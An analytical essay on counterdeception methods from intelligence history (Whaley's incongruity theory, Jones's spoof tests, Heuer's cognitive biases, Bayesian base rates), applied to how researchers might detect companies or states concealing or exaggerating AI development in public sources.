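# Counterdeception Analysis Methods for Open-Source Monitoring

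## What deception and counterdeception mean for open-source monitoring

Counterdeception analysis means detecting when someone is feeding an observer false evidence or hiding true evidence. Intelligence officers and historians of war developed most of its methods with armies, missiles and spies in mind. Researchers, journalists and policy institutes now face the same problem in open-source monitoring, where they follow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through published papers, job adverts, trade records, commercial satellite images and company statements. They reach wrong conclusions when a company or state succeeds in misleading them through this public material.

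### Denial, deception and counterdeception

Deception is deliberate action to make a target believe something false. The deceiver hides true evidence (denial), shows false evidence, or does both. Libya did both in 1990 at its chemical weapons plant in Rabta. According to James Bruce's *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020), the Libyans painted burn marks on the factory walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances, so that foreign governments would think a fire had put the plant out of action. There had been no fire, and the plant went on making chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies at first reported the fire as real, but corrected the report after an analyst who had recently taken a CIA course on deception re-examined the evidence.

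Bruce, a retired CIA officer, distinguishes denial, which impairs the collection of intelligence, from deception, which puts misleading material into what is collected. In *Midway Revisited*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, Stech and Elsässer (2004) count hiding as part of deception. Their usage is more convenient because a state that hides a factory usually has to show something harmless in its place.

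Bruce's definition includes true information that the deceiver has selected or tailored, which matters to anyone who works from public sources. It also names social media among the channels. A company that publishes only its best test results may mislead readers without saying anything false. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Richards Heuer (1981) listed the usual channels as statements by officials and leaks to journalists, which both reach newspapers directly, along with double agents and the spoofing of technical sensors.

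Counterdeception has a wide and a narrow sense. In *On Countering Strategic Deception* (1973), William Harris wanted a capability to detect, neutralise and undermine foreign deception. Stech and Elsässer use the term only for recognising that a deception is under way, which they say an analyst can do without learning what the adversary is really up to. The narrow sense fits open-source monitoring better. A researcher may be able to work out that photographs of a factory are staged, but she usually cannot do anything to the people who staged them and may never find out what the factory makes.

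Three men did most to show how analysts might recognize deception. Barton Whaley, an American scholar, collected historical cases of military deception and argued that a fake always leaves some detail that does not fit. His annotated bibliography of the field, written for a committee of US intelligence officials, runs to 676 pages, according to a 2009 blog notice, MountainRunner's *Detecting Deception*. Heuer, a CIA veteran, studied the errors that analysts make with evidence and devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure for scoring all the evidence against all the explanations. R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on countermeasures to the German air force in the Second World War, compared what different kinds of source reported about the same object. The CIA's editors, introducing his article *The Scientific Intelligencer*, called him the father of British scientific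 intelligence. Stech and Elsässer use Whaley's work to notice the odd detail, Jones's to decide whether it is more than an instrument error, and Heuer's to weigh deception against the other explanations.

### What monitors of AI watch

An indicator is an observable sign that one would expect if a given activity were taking place. Monitors of AI look for indicators in five main places. Research papers show which teams work on what, and sometimes how much computing they used. Job adverts show what firms are planning. For example, a firm hiring engineers to keep tens of thousands of chips running together is probably building a training cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to train one model. Trade records help trace the chips. Satellite images and building permits show data centres under construction, along with their substations and cooling plant. Company claims cover much of the rest,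 such as a new model's size and its scores on standard tests.

The observed party writes the papers, adverts and claims itself. Outsiders produce the trade records and satellite images, so these are harder to corrupt. But a buyer can still route chips through a shell company, and satellite images do not show what is inside a building.

Deception can lead an analyst to overestimate or underestimate an activity. Concealment makes an activity look smaller or more ordinary than it is. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts for its wartime leadership near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them as research and development sites. Bruce credits their discovery to a US Air Force group that, in the early 1980s, compared ten years of overhead images and looked for anomalous changes. An AI developer could try to hide a training cluster by describing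 it as ordinary cloud capacity or by spreading it over several sites that each look unremarkable.

Exaggeration makes an activity look larger or more advanced. Stech and Elsässer imagine a Middle Eastern country that deliberately releases krypton gas, which foreign analysts associate with a nuclear programme, hoping to deter its neighbours from attacking. In AI the possible audiences are more varied. A company may want to impress investors or win a government contract, and a state may want foreign officials to believe that their chip export restrictions have already failed. An analyst who expects only concealment is easily misled by exaggeration, since she will tend to assume that a boast reveals only part of a larger activity.

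### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Most counterdeception starts from an incongruity, a detail that does not fit how the thing shown should look or what the rest of the evidence implies. (Stech and Elsässer call it an anomaly.) How far an incongruity should change the analyst's assessment depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often deception occurs in comparable cases, before considering the evidence at hand. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if there is deception than if there is none.

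Suppose that deception is present in 5% of cases, and that a certain incongruity turns up in 80% of deceptive cases and 20% of honest ones. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are deceptive and 40 of those show the incongruity. The other 950 are honest, and 190 of those show it too. An analyst who finds the incongruity is therefore looking at one of 230 cases, of which 40 are deceptive:

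P(deception | incongruity) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The incongruity more than triples the probability of deception, but honesty is still almost five times as likely. The calculation is quicker in odds. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 gives odds of 4 to 19. To reach even odds from this base rate, an analyst would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Evidence is diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1, because it then separates the hypotheses. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, even if it looks suspicious.

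Analysts tend to neglect the 20%, the rate at which the same sign appears in honest cases. Stech and Elsässer again use krypton as the example. An analyst detects the gas, recalls that it is associated with uranium enrichment, and concludes that the country probably has a weapons programme. (Krypton is better known as a by-product of reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but the logic does not depend on this.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines the gas may be quite likely to appear even without a nuclear programme. Detecting it would then be only weak evidence of one.

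Incongruities also appear without a coordinated deception, as when a sensor breaks, a paid informant invents a story, or a translator gets a date wrong. Stech and Elsässer call this kind of trouble at a single point of observation "local" deception and denial, and an adversary's coordinated effort "global" deception. Fog and a smokescreen look the same on one satellite image. Stech and Elsässer expect the difference to emerge over time and across sources, because a smokescreen is part of a story that the adversary has to keep consistent, while fog is not.

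The other quantity, the base rate, is harder to find, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If deception were present in 30% of comparable cases, the same incongruity would bring the probability to about 63%. Bruce concedes that major deception is infrequent, but in his study of eight major intelligence failures, denial had contributed to all eight and deception to six. Because he chose the cases for being failures, that fraction measures how common deception is among failures and leaves out the many occasions when nobody was deceiving anyone. An analyst who mistakenly used 75% as the base rate would be 92% sure of deception from one incongruity. Nobody has counted how often AI developers practice deception, either overall or among failures, so a monitor has to choose a base rate, defend it, and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

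A second incongruity helps if it is independent of the first. Another sign with the same ratio of 4 moves the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%, and a third takes them to 77%. Such signs can come from independent channels, which are sources of evidence that do not share an origin and that one act of deception cannot corrupt together. Agreement between channels that share an origin is much weaker evidence than it seems. Bruce recalls that in the early 1980s staff at the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy body, noticed that secret intelligence reports contained the same themes as Soviet propaganda for Western academics and journalists. If Moscow had supplied both the public and the secret material, the match was not confirmation.

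### Missed deceptions and false alarms

Every method of detecting deception can fail in two ways. It can miss a deception that is there, or it can raise a false alarm, a finding of deception where there was none. In the example above, an analyst who declares deception at every incongruity misses 10 of the 50 real deceptions and wrongly accuses 190 honest parties. She can change the rule, but not for free. Suppose there are two independent signs, each with the same 80% and 20%:

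| Rule for declaring deception | Found, of 50 deceptions | Missed | False alarms, of 950 honest cases | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is present | 48 | 2 | 342 | 12% |
| The first sign is present | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Both signs are present | 32 | 18 | 38 | 46% |

Each row trades one failure for the other. Better evidence, with a higher likelihood ratio, is the only thing that improves both at once.

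Advice on deception often considers only one kind of case. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, and found that each time officials had discounted specific warning signs because the signs clashed with long-held assumptions. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer thought this might well be right as far as it went, but Ben-Zvi had left out the occasions when officials correctly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. Giving such signs more weight in every case would also produce more false alarms.

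False alarms also do harm. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and within two years Egypt and Israel had signed a peace treaty. Heuer points out that a deceiver can also deliberately provoke several false warnings, which will make the watchers more sceptical of the real one. In open-source work, the accused may be a company that can sue or a researcher whose foreign surname invites suspicion. A monitor who makes too many false accusations also loses the readers she needs when she is right.

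The historical record also makes suspicion look more accurate than it is, because historians write about deceptions and much less about the times when someone suspected a deception and there was none. A success like Rabta shows that a method can catch a deception, but to judge the method we also need to know how many genuine fires it would have called staged.

### Why official interest rose and fell

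In 1973 Harris, working only from public sources, found no sign that the United States had a systematic counterdeception capability, though he warned that the public record was unclear. He seems to have been right. According to Bruce, the government had produced occasional studies, including one by naval intelligence in 1946 and a joint estimate in 1957, but had no counterdeception organisation.

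That changed under William Casey, who ran the CIA from 1981 to 1987 and collected books on deception. Arms control had made the subject urgent because Washington had to verify that the Soviets were complying with treaties, and spies had sold Moscow details of the satellites used for verification. In 1983 President Reagan ordered the agencies to train and equip people to analyse Soviet concealment and deception. The CIA had set up a group of fewer than ten analysts the year before. An inter-agency committee followed in 1984, and a seven-day course, which Heuer helped to teach, in 1985.

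Many insiders disliked this. Officers in the CIA's operations directorate were still recovering from an earlier hunt for an all-embracing Soviet deception, which had badly damaged their work. At a conference of about 75 senior officials in 1984, participants disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever practised strategic deception against the United States, or even could. Bruce sorted them into believers, non-believers and agnostics, and thought few if any had changed their minds by the end.

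Soon after Casey left, managers broke up the CIA group and reassigned its posts, and the training office later dropped the course for lack of interest. James Woolsey, director from 1993 to 1995, compared this to a navy that does not teach its sailors to swim. He ordered the agencies to rebuild and brought in R. V. Jones to receive an award. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, the talk he gave on that visit, Jones said he had gained most of his experience about fifty years earlier. With support from Congress, the revival went further than Casey's. In 1998 analysts completed an estimate of ten states' deception capabilities, and a graduate programme that opened in 2002 eventually produced more than 750 alumni. Yet Bruce dates the second decline to the years just after the September 2001 attacks.

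He gives three causes. The work belonged partly to collection, partly to analysis and partly to counterintelligence, so no department wanted it. Managers came to believe that every analyst was now a deception analyst, and let the specialists go. Funding went to threats that were easier to see. His account of Rabta suggests a further reason. Publishing the discovery was controversial inside the government because exposing a successful deception also exposes the colleagues who fell for it. An institute that publicly monitors AI has the same disincentive, since exposing a deception could show that its own past reports were wrong.

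Bruce took part in most of these events and wants the discipline revived, which is a reason for caution about his larger claims. He writes that gaps in intelligence on priority targets "don't happen by accident" and are nearly always the result of successful denial. This claim is too strong because it leaves almost no probability that a gap could arise without denial, which is another form of the krypton mistake. Heuer had warned decades earlier that observers overestimate how much of a foreign government's behaviour is planned. A laboratory that stops publishing may be hiding a breakthrough from foreign analysts, but it may also be protecting a product from competitors or have nothing worth publishing.

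## Whaley's study of military surprise and his theory of incongruities

In the 1960s, the leading explanation of surprise attacks was noise, meaning irrelevant reports that obscured the warnings. Roberta Wohlstetter had argued in her study of Pearl Harbor (1962) that American officials received plenty of signs of the coming attack, but only hindsight could separate them from the noise. Barton Whaley accepted her model and applied it to Hitler's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, but unexpectedly found that the Germans had deliberately misled Stalin. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) then examined 168 battles from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968 for surprise, deception and advance warnings, to see which explanation fitted more cases. He held a top-secret clearance but worked entirely from published sources.

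Whaley's choice of explanation matters for detection. If noise causes most surprises, an analyst can do little except collect more reports. But a deceiver plans his false signals, and an analyst who knows that such plans exist can look for one. Whaley claimed that his model, unlike Wohlstetter's, could help to predict or prevent surprise attacks.

Heuer reports that in Whaley's study, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was attempted, and 79% of the cases exploited something the target already believed. Some warning reached the victim in every case, and Whaley attributed at most 4 of 61 strategic surprises mainly to the attacker's security.

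### How the battles got into the count

Whaley sorted his battles into three groups. The first contained 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception, which he believed were all, or virtually all, that had occurred in the wars he covered. The second contained 47 examples of tactical surprise or deception, and the third contained 53 battles in which he had specific evidence of neither. He chose the examples in the second and third groups by hand, and he warned readers that none of the groups was a statistical sample.

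The 68 cases look safer than the others because they are supposed to be complete, but Whaley's search method was likely to miss deceptions that failed. Only six cases came to his attention already labelled as deceptions. For the rest, he looked for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, and if he found any, he searched for confirmation in independent sources. He also treated lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good results as clues. All of these clues lead from a successful attack back to the deception behind it. A failed deception would have produced no surprise and no lopsided casualties, so it would have entered the record only if somebody later wrote about it, and officers seldom describe failed deceptions in their memoirs.

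A success rate of 91% means odds of about 10 to 1. If Whaley's search was half as likely to find a failed deception as a successful one, the true odds were 5 to 1, or a success rate of 83%. If it was one-fifth as likely, the true rate was 67%, and if one-tenth as likely, about 50%. Nobody knows which of these is closest. Even a 50% success rate would make deception worthwhile for an attacker, since a ruse usually takes few resources compared with a battle. The finding that deception often works therefore probably holds, but 91% is not a reliable estimate of how often it succeeds. The figure also doesn't measure the base rate of deception, because it is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of all cases in which deception was attempted.

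It is also unclear what counts as a successful deception. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) distinguish three aims: the deceiver wants the target to believe something, to act on the belief, and to act in a way that benefits the deceiver. They complain that deceptions often get credit for achieving only the first. The Allied deception before the Normandy landings achieved all three, because strong German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after D-Day to repel a second invasion that never came. Other deceptions only leave the target unsure what to believe, so that he spreads his forces thinly. This helps the deceiver but is a much smaller achievement than convincing the target of a particular falsehood. Daniel and colleagues found that attempts to convince the target often end up only confusing him. Whaley later admitted that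 his own scale for the degree of surprise was crude.

Whaley also concluded that the deceiver nearly always won, however skilled the victim was at deception. The British ran the most methodical deceptions of the Second World War, yet they kept expecting a German invasion of Britain for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it. Whaley called this finding offensive to common sense but irrefutable. It is open to dispute because, given how he found his cases, those in which a skilled victim saw through the ruse are the most likely to be missing.

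The 79% figure has a different weakness, which is that it cannot show whether exploiting a target's beliefs helps. That would require comparing the success rates of deceptions that did and did not exploit them, and a 91% success rate leaves only about six failures among the 68 cases, too few for a comparison. Hindsight may also inflate the figure, because once we know that a general made the wrong choice, it is easy to find some earlier belief of his that explains it. Still, laboratory psychology also supports the idea that people accept what they already expect.

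### The ten leaked plans

Whaley found ten cases in which detailed war plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans but rejected four of the five genuine sets. In 1943, in the best-known fake of the period, British officers floated a corpse carrying false letters ashore in Spain, and the Germans concluded that the Allies would attack Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily.

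Someone who judged by coin toss would get at least nine out of ten wrong only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the selection of cases is a good one. If an enemy believes a genuine plan, he prepares for the attack. The attacker may then notice the preparations and call off the attack, or go ahead without achieving surprise. Either way, the episode is less likely to enter a collection of surprises. A fake plan that the enemy sees through is likely to be left out for the same reason. The collection would therefore contain mostly mistakes.

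A second explanation does not depend on how Whaley collected the cases. A deceiver designs a fake plan to be believable, so it will usually match what the enemy expects. A commander who wants surprise picks a genuine plan partly because the enemy does not expect it. An analyst who judges plans by whether they match expectations will therefore tend to accept the fake ones and reject the genuine ones. Heuer took the result as a sign that people often see deception where there is none, which is compatible with this explanation.

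Analysts who monitor AI also receive leaked documents. Suppose a roadmap leaks from a Chinese laboratory and confirms exactly what officials in Washington already fear. The match is weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a forger would have aimed for it. Half of Whaley's ten wartime cases were fakes, but it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for company leaks, most of which probably come from careless or unhappy employees.

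### Six ways to deceive

*Stratagem* contained little advice on detecting deception. Whaley wrote that a target who suspects deception can act as if there were none, guard against every possibility, choose at random, or panic. None of these responses would help him find out whether he is being deceived. Guarding against every possibility works only if he is as many times stronger than his opponent as there are possibilities.

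In 1970 William Harris returned from a stay at the RAND Corporation with three papers by R. V. Jones and urged Whaley to read them. Whaley later said they had opened his mind to the possibilities of counterdeception. He set out a general theory in *Toward a General Theory of Deception* (1982) and developed it in *Cheating* (1982), with the historian J. Bowyer Bell, and *Detecting Deception* (2002), with the magician Jeffrey Busby. Whaley meant the theory to cover conjuring and cheating at cards as well as war, and a magicians' journal reprinted the 1982 paper.

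The theory divides deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods for each. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Method | What the deceiver does | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Hiding:* masking | Makes the real thing blend into its surroundings | Installs a training cluster on a large cloud campus that already uses a lot of power |
| *Hiding:* repackaging | Gives the real thing the look of something else | Registers the cluster as a weather-forecasting centre |
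| *Hiding:* dazzling | Leaves the real thing in view but obscures its nature with confusing detail | Lets officials quote a dozen conflicting chip counts |
| *Showing:* mimicking | Makes a false thing copy a real one | Puts its own name on another developer's model |
| *Showing:* inventing | Creates a false thing that has no original | Announces a model that does not exist |
| *Showing:* decoying | Draws attention away from the real thing with a false one | Gives journalists tours of a small laboratory while the main work goes on elsewhere |

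Whaley held that every deception combines hiding and showing. The operators of the supposed weather centre hide a cluster and show a weather centre. Even denial alone shows an ordinary scene with nothing in it.

The categories help an analyst mainly by widening the search. Someone who looks only for hidden buildings is looking for masking, and may overlook a building that stands in plain view under the wrong name. Dazzling needs a different response because the deceiver overloads the analyst with material to stop her from settling on any answer. It corresponds to the deceptions that Daniel and colleagues describe as increasing ambiguity.

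### Why a fake should leave incongruities

The theory's central claim is that no deception can be perfect. A real weather centre employs meteorologists, issues forecasts, answers to users and orders the kind of computers that forecasting needs. A training cluster disguised as one has the properties of a cluster that its operators fail to hide and the properties of a weather centre that they manage to imitate. If they hid every property of the cluster and imitated every property of a weather centre, they would have built a weather centre. So something that ought to be there is missing, or something that ought not to be there is present. Whaley and Busby concluded that every deception leaves at least two clues, one from what the deceiver hides and one from what he shows in its place.

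The argument is logically hard to fault, but it establishes only that an incongruity exists, not that the analyst can observe it. The staff of the weather centre may know that it has never issued a forecast, while a researcher with satellite images sees only a roof and some cooling units. Failed searches cannot refute the argument either, because a believer can always reply that the analyst should have looked harder.

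A more serious problem is that a real thing, though always consistent with itself, may not match the analyst's idea of it. A genuine weather centre might rent out spare computing time at night, and its electricity use would then look odd to someone who did not know this. Under the theory, deceptive cases always contain incongruities, but honest ones may also appear to. In the earlier arithmetic, the theory raises the 80% but does not change the 20%. The analyst can reduce the 20% only by learning a great deal about how ordinary weather centres, laboratories or chip factories behave.

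Deception that uses selected true statements is even harder to detect. When a company publishes only its best test results, the incongruity is that other results are missing, and an analyst will notice this only if she knows which tests such a company normally reports.

Whaley and Busby's procedure for finding incongruities is the ombudsman method. An ombudsman is an official who takes up complaints that an organisation would rather ignore, and the analyst does the same with details that do not fit. She first notices a detail that clashes with the thing shown or with her other evidence. She then looks for an explanation, deceptive or innocent, that would make the detail normal. Each explanation implies other things she should be able to observe, and she looks for them, preferably in a source independent of the first. If the weather centre is really a cluster, it should be buying far more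 networking equipment than forecasting needs. If it rents out computing time, it should have customers. Whaley compared this reasoning to that of detectives and physicists, who also work backwards from an odd observation to a cause and then test it.

The last step matters most, because an analyst who stops after the first has found only an anomaly. Whaley described his method as forward-looking, even though all his own cases were in the past. He argued that he knew from hindsight only that the victims were surprised, not why. This is partly fair, but knowing that a surprise had happened gave him a large advantage over a monitor following two hundred companies, because he knew which episodes were worth searching. In 2007, in a new introduction to *Stratagem*, he was still asking other researchers to test how well counterdeception techniques work. Psychologists have since run some such experiments.

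### Jones's tests for a spoof

R. V. Jones reached a similar idea through practical jokes, which he both played and theorised about. In his memoir *Most Secret War* he wrote that the object of a practical joke is to create an incongruity. *Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter from MITRE, notes that some writers credit him rather than Whaley with the analysis of incongruities. Jones also went further than Whaley in saying where to look, proposing four kinds of test for whether an object or signal is fake.

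One is to examine it through more channels at once. A dummy tank may fool a camera, but it does not give off the heat of an engine, and a radio operator near it will not hear a crew. Suppose that a fake has a 20% chance of showing an incongruity in any one independent channel, and that an honest subject shows some oddity in 5% of channels. The chance that a fake shows at least one incongruity in n channels is then

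1 − 0.8ⁿ

and the corresponding chance for an honest subject is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With these invented figures we get:

| Independent channels | Fakes with at least one oddity | Honest subjects with at least one oddity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 2.2 |

Checking more channels catches more fakes, but it also turns up more oddities in honest subjects, so a single oddity is weaker evidence. The analyst should therefore count how many channels disagree. Here, two or more oddities in ten channels are about 7 times as likely from a fake as from an honest subject. Finding no oddities also becomes informative, because only 11% of fakes pass ten channels without one, compared with 60% of honest subjects.

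Jones also recommended examining evidence at both finer and coarser resolution. At finer resolution the dummy tank has no bolts, and at coarser resolution a whole armoured division may have no fuel depots or repair yards behind it. Analysts find the closer look more natural and often forget the wider one. To assess a claimed AI cluster, an analyst can examine the cabling in a published photograph and also check whether the firm's power contracts, debts and hiring are consistent with owning a cluster of that size.

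Another test is to compare variances as well as averages. Forgers usually get the average right but tend to get the scatter wrong. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that Gregor Mendel's results with peas fitted the theory too closely, and he suspected that an assistant had tidied the figures. The same check works on test scores. Suppose a company claims to have run its model on five randomly drawn sets of 100 questions and reports 69, 70, 70, 71 and 70 correct. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the score on each set should vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A single score falls between 69 and 71 about a quarter of the time, and five in a row do so about once in 900 attempts. That would be good reason to question the results, although the company may only have picked its most consistent runs or rounded carelessly.

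The fourth test is to run an experiment that forces the adversary to reveal more. In December 1942 the RAF sent a Wellington bomber towards Germany as bait, so that a German night fighter would attack it and the crew could record the fighter's radar signals. The crew recorded them, but the aircraft was badly damaged and several men were wounded. Open-source monitors can run gentler experiments, such as asking a company to run its model on a new set of questions or requesting a video call from a site at short notice. A deceiver who agrees has to improvise. The adversary may refuse, but honest firms also refuse because of cost or secrecy, so a refusal is weak evidence.

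These tests are related to a problem for deceivers that later writers called Jones's dilemma. Deception becomes harder as the target gains channels, because a slip in any of them might expose it. But if the deceiver controls all the channels, each additional one makes the false story more convincing. Military planners know that they cannot avoid this problem by saying very little. McPherson (2010), in *Deception Recognition*, writes that a false story must be believable, verifiable, consistent and executable. The story has to appear in more than one place for the target to verify it.

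Jones liked to tell of a hoax that shows how vulnerable a target is when the deceiver controls the channel. A young physicist discovered that he could see into a newspaper reporter's room from his laboratory, so he telephoned the reporter and claimed to have invented a telephone that transmitted pictures. The sceptical reporter tested him by striking poses, and the physicist described each one correctly. A visit to the laboratory would have exposed the hoax, but the reporter's tests all went through the channel the hoaxer had chosen, so each one strengthened the reporter's belief.

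A monitor of AI can make the reporter's mistake. A company's blog, research papers, job adverts and staff interviews look like four channels, but one communications department may approve them all. If so, together they are weaker evidence than one record from an electricity grid operator, which the company cannot edit. Whaley measured the sophistication of a deception by counting the types of channel the deceiver used to convey it, and found this measure crude but surprisingly effective. He later suggested weighting the channels differently. A monitor should weight each channel mainly by how hard it would be for the subject to control.

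Jones and Whaley both believed that the analyst has the advantage over the deceiver, because the analyst needs to find only one mistake. But the MITRE chapter cites Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, on the persistent difficulty of exposing deception, and Scot Macdonald, who thinks that new technologies and channels generally help the deceiver. The battles Whaley studied fit Handel's view better, since some warning got through in every case and the deceivers still usually won. The two views are partly compatible, because Jones and Whaley were describing what an analyst could find if she looked in the right places, while Handel was describing what analysts had found. But a monitor of AI cannot choose all the places where she looks, so she should not count on having the advantage.

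### Germany's hidden and exaggerated air force

Germany's rearmament between the world wars is a good test of these ideas because the deception lasted twenty years and changed direction halfway. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to have an air force. Whaley's book *Covert German Rearmament* (1984) describes how successive governments evaded the treaty and divides the story into three periods. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), an article in the CIA's journal, follows the air force through them: evasion under Allied inspection until 1926, rearmament without inspectors from 1927, and rearmament combined with bluff from 1935.

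Some of the first deceivers were businessmen. The Dutch aircraft manufacturer Anthony Fokker hid fighters in German barns and took them by train to the Netherlands, along with 400 engines. He left a few aircraft behind as decoys so that inspectors would not suspect he had removed about 120 others. The inspectors made more than 800 visits within six weeks in the autumn of 1924, but staff at the sites often knew they were coming. The inspectors also spent time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be turned into machine guns.

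The most important work took place in Soviet Russia, where Allied inspectors could not go. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, was eager to work with the Soviets because, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, theirs was the only other European state equally hostile to the postwar order. Under secret agreements made in 1922, the Germans set up a flying school and test centre at Lipetsk. They discharged officers from the army for the duration of their training there and disguised the aircraft they flew in as mail planes. In Berlin, the ministry renamed its aviation staff the Army Command Inspectorate of Weapons Schools. Much of this was repackaging, and it worked because Germany had a real and growing civil aviation sector. The Allies allowed a commercial flying school, and in 1926 they agreed that Germany could build high-performance aircraft for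 air shows and speed records.

Public sources nevertheless revealed a good deal. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced them in parliament. The Allies withdrew their inspectors the following month. The inspectors' final report stated that Germany had never intended to disarm, but it had little effect in London or Paris. In 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article on the hidden military side of German aviation, which hinted that some of the aircraft were not in Germany. In 1931 a court sentenced its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for betraying military secrets. The conviction was itself strong evidence of a secret air programme, because a government without one would be unlikely to convict an editor of revealing it.

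A less obvious sign came in 1932, when the defence ministry classified its lists of officers for the first time. The lists would have revealed more officers than the treaty allowed, and enough trained pilots for an air force. The sudden disappearance of a routine publication is an incongruity that any reader of official documents could have noticed. By January 1934 the Berlin correspondent of *The Times* was reporting that military training had intensified remarkably, and expected rearmament in equipment to keep pace.

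The incongruities that Whaley's theory predicts were present, and several were in print. The inspectors detected the deception, but their governments did not act. Each sign had an innocent explanation when taken alone, since pilots also fly mail and airlines also need airfields. Governments wanted conclusive proof, and the inspectors had no single document or hangar that provided it. Britain and France had also just signed the Locarno treaties with Germany (1925), which guaranteed its western borders, and had welcomed it into the League of Nations. They did not want to accept the inspectors' verdict because that would have meant reopening a settlement they were pleased with.

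In 1933 the German government announced that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets over Berlin, and hinted that they were Soviet. The bombers did not exist, and Whaley calls this kind of deception inventing. Hitler used the story to argue that Germany was defenceless. In March 1935 he took the opposite line, and the government revealed that it had an air force and, by Gordon's account, claimed that the force was stronger than Britain's.

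German officials set about making false claims about the strength of their air force look true. They repainted Junkers 52 transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in large formations over crowds and foreign observers, together with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. At air displays they showed a hand-built version of the Dornier 17 bomber that outran foreign fighters, but the mass-produced version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. Meanwhile, they continued to conceal other military preparations. The Heinkel 111 entered service as an airliner with a smoking lounge that its designers had meant to become a bomb bay. The published military budget had reached about 340 million reichsmarks in 1936, while a secret one came to more than three billion. The government was therefore understating its spending and overstating its current strength.

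Gordon thinks that British officials accepted low estimates of German air strength for years and then, within months, accepted inflated ones. Each estimate suited what people were inclined to believe at the time. In the 1920s they wanted disarmament to have worked. By the mid-1930s they were afraid of bombing and said so in public, so Berlin could tell that a bluff would be taken seriously. The earlier concealment may have helped the later exaggeration, since someone who has just learned that Germany was hiding aircraft will easily believe that it was hiding a great many. An analyst who discovers that a subject deceives has reason to distrust its statements, but does not know from this in which direction they are wrong.

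Jones's tests would have helped more with the exaggeration than with the concealment. The crowds saw aircraft through one channel, a display that the German air force controlled. Closer inspection would have found transports without bombing equipment. A wider view would have meant comparing the number of aircraft in the air with the number German factories could build and the number of crews the schools could train. Variance matters too, because one outstanding Dornier is weak evidence of how good the average Dornier off the production line was.

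The American aviator Charles Lindbergh seemed to offer independent confirmation. He was a foreigner with no obvious reason to lie, and he knew aircraft well. After the Germans let him tour their factories and fly their planes, he concluded that they had superior designs and could mass-produce them, and told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took this assessment to the Munich conference in 1938. But Lindbergh's evidence was not independent, because his hosts had chosen the factories and aircraft he saw. A journalist who tours an AI company's data centre at its invitation is in the same position.

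## The defector Yuri Nosenko and Heuer's account of how analysts misjudge deception

Whaley and Jones studied deceivers and the traces they leave, while Heuer's 1981 article is about the people who interpret those traces. Heuer tries to explain why analysts miss deceptions that left plenty of clues and sometimes find deceptions that do not exist. He reviewed recent psychology experiments and asked what each result would mean for planning and detecting deception. He was interested in cognitive biases, which are errors that lean consistently in one direction and affect people even when they have no personal or political stake in the answer.

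Most of Heuer's evidence came from laboratories, and he conceded that it is difficult to show that a particular bias caused a particular intelligence failure. He had discussed the experiments with experienced analysts on training courses, and they broadly agreed that the same errors affected their own work. Their agreement is only modest support, because people who recognise an error in a classroom may not know how often it changes their conclusions.

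### Biases that help the deceiver

Expectations influence perception most when the evidence is ambiguous, and analysts nearly always work with ambiguous evidence. They also start work on a problem when the evidence is least clear. Heuer cites a 1964 experiment in which Bruner and Potter found that people who had first seen a blurred picture still had trouble recognising it after it became sharper. Similarly, an analyst who has followed a laboratory since the first rumours may judge it less well than a newcomer who sees only the latest evidence.

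Information also arrives in small pieces. After the 1973 Arab attack on Israel, American agencies reviewed their performance and found that analysts had been comparing each day's reports with the previous day's. No single report was strong enough to change their view, and nobody considered all the reports together. Once an analyst has put a view in writing, she and her employer also have an interest in defending it.

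A deceiver should therefore choose a false story that the target already half believes, because the target will then explain away contradictory evidence. Heuer's most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they secretly controlled to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that the man had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

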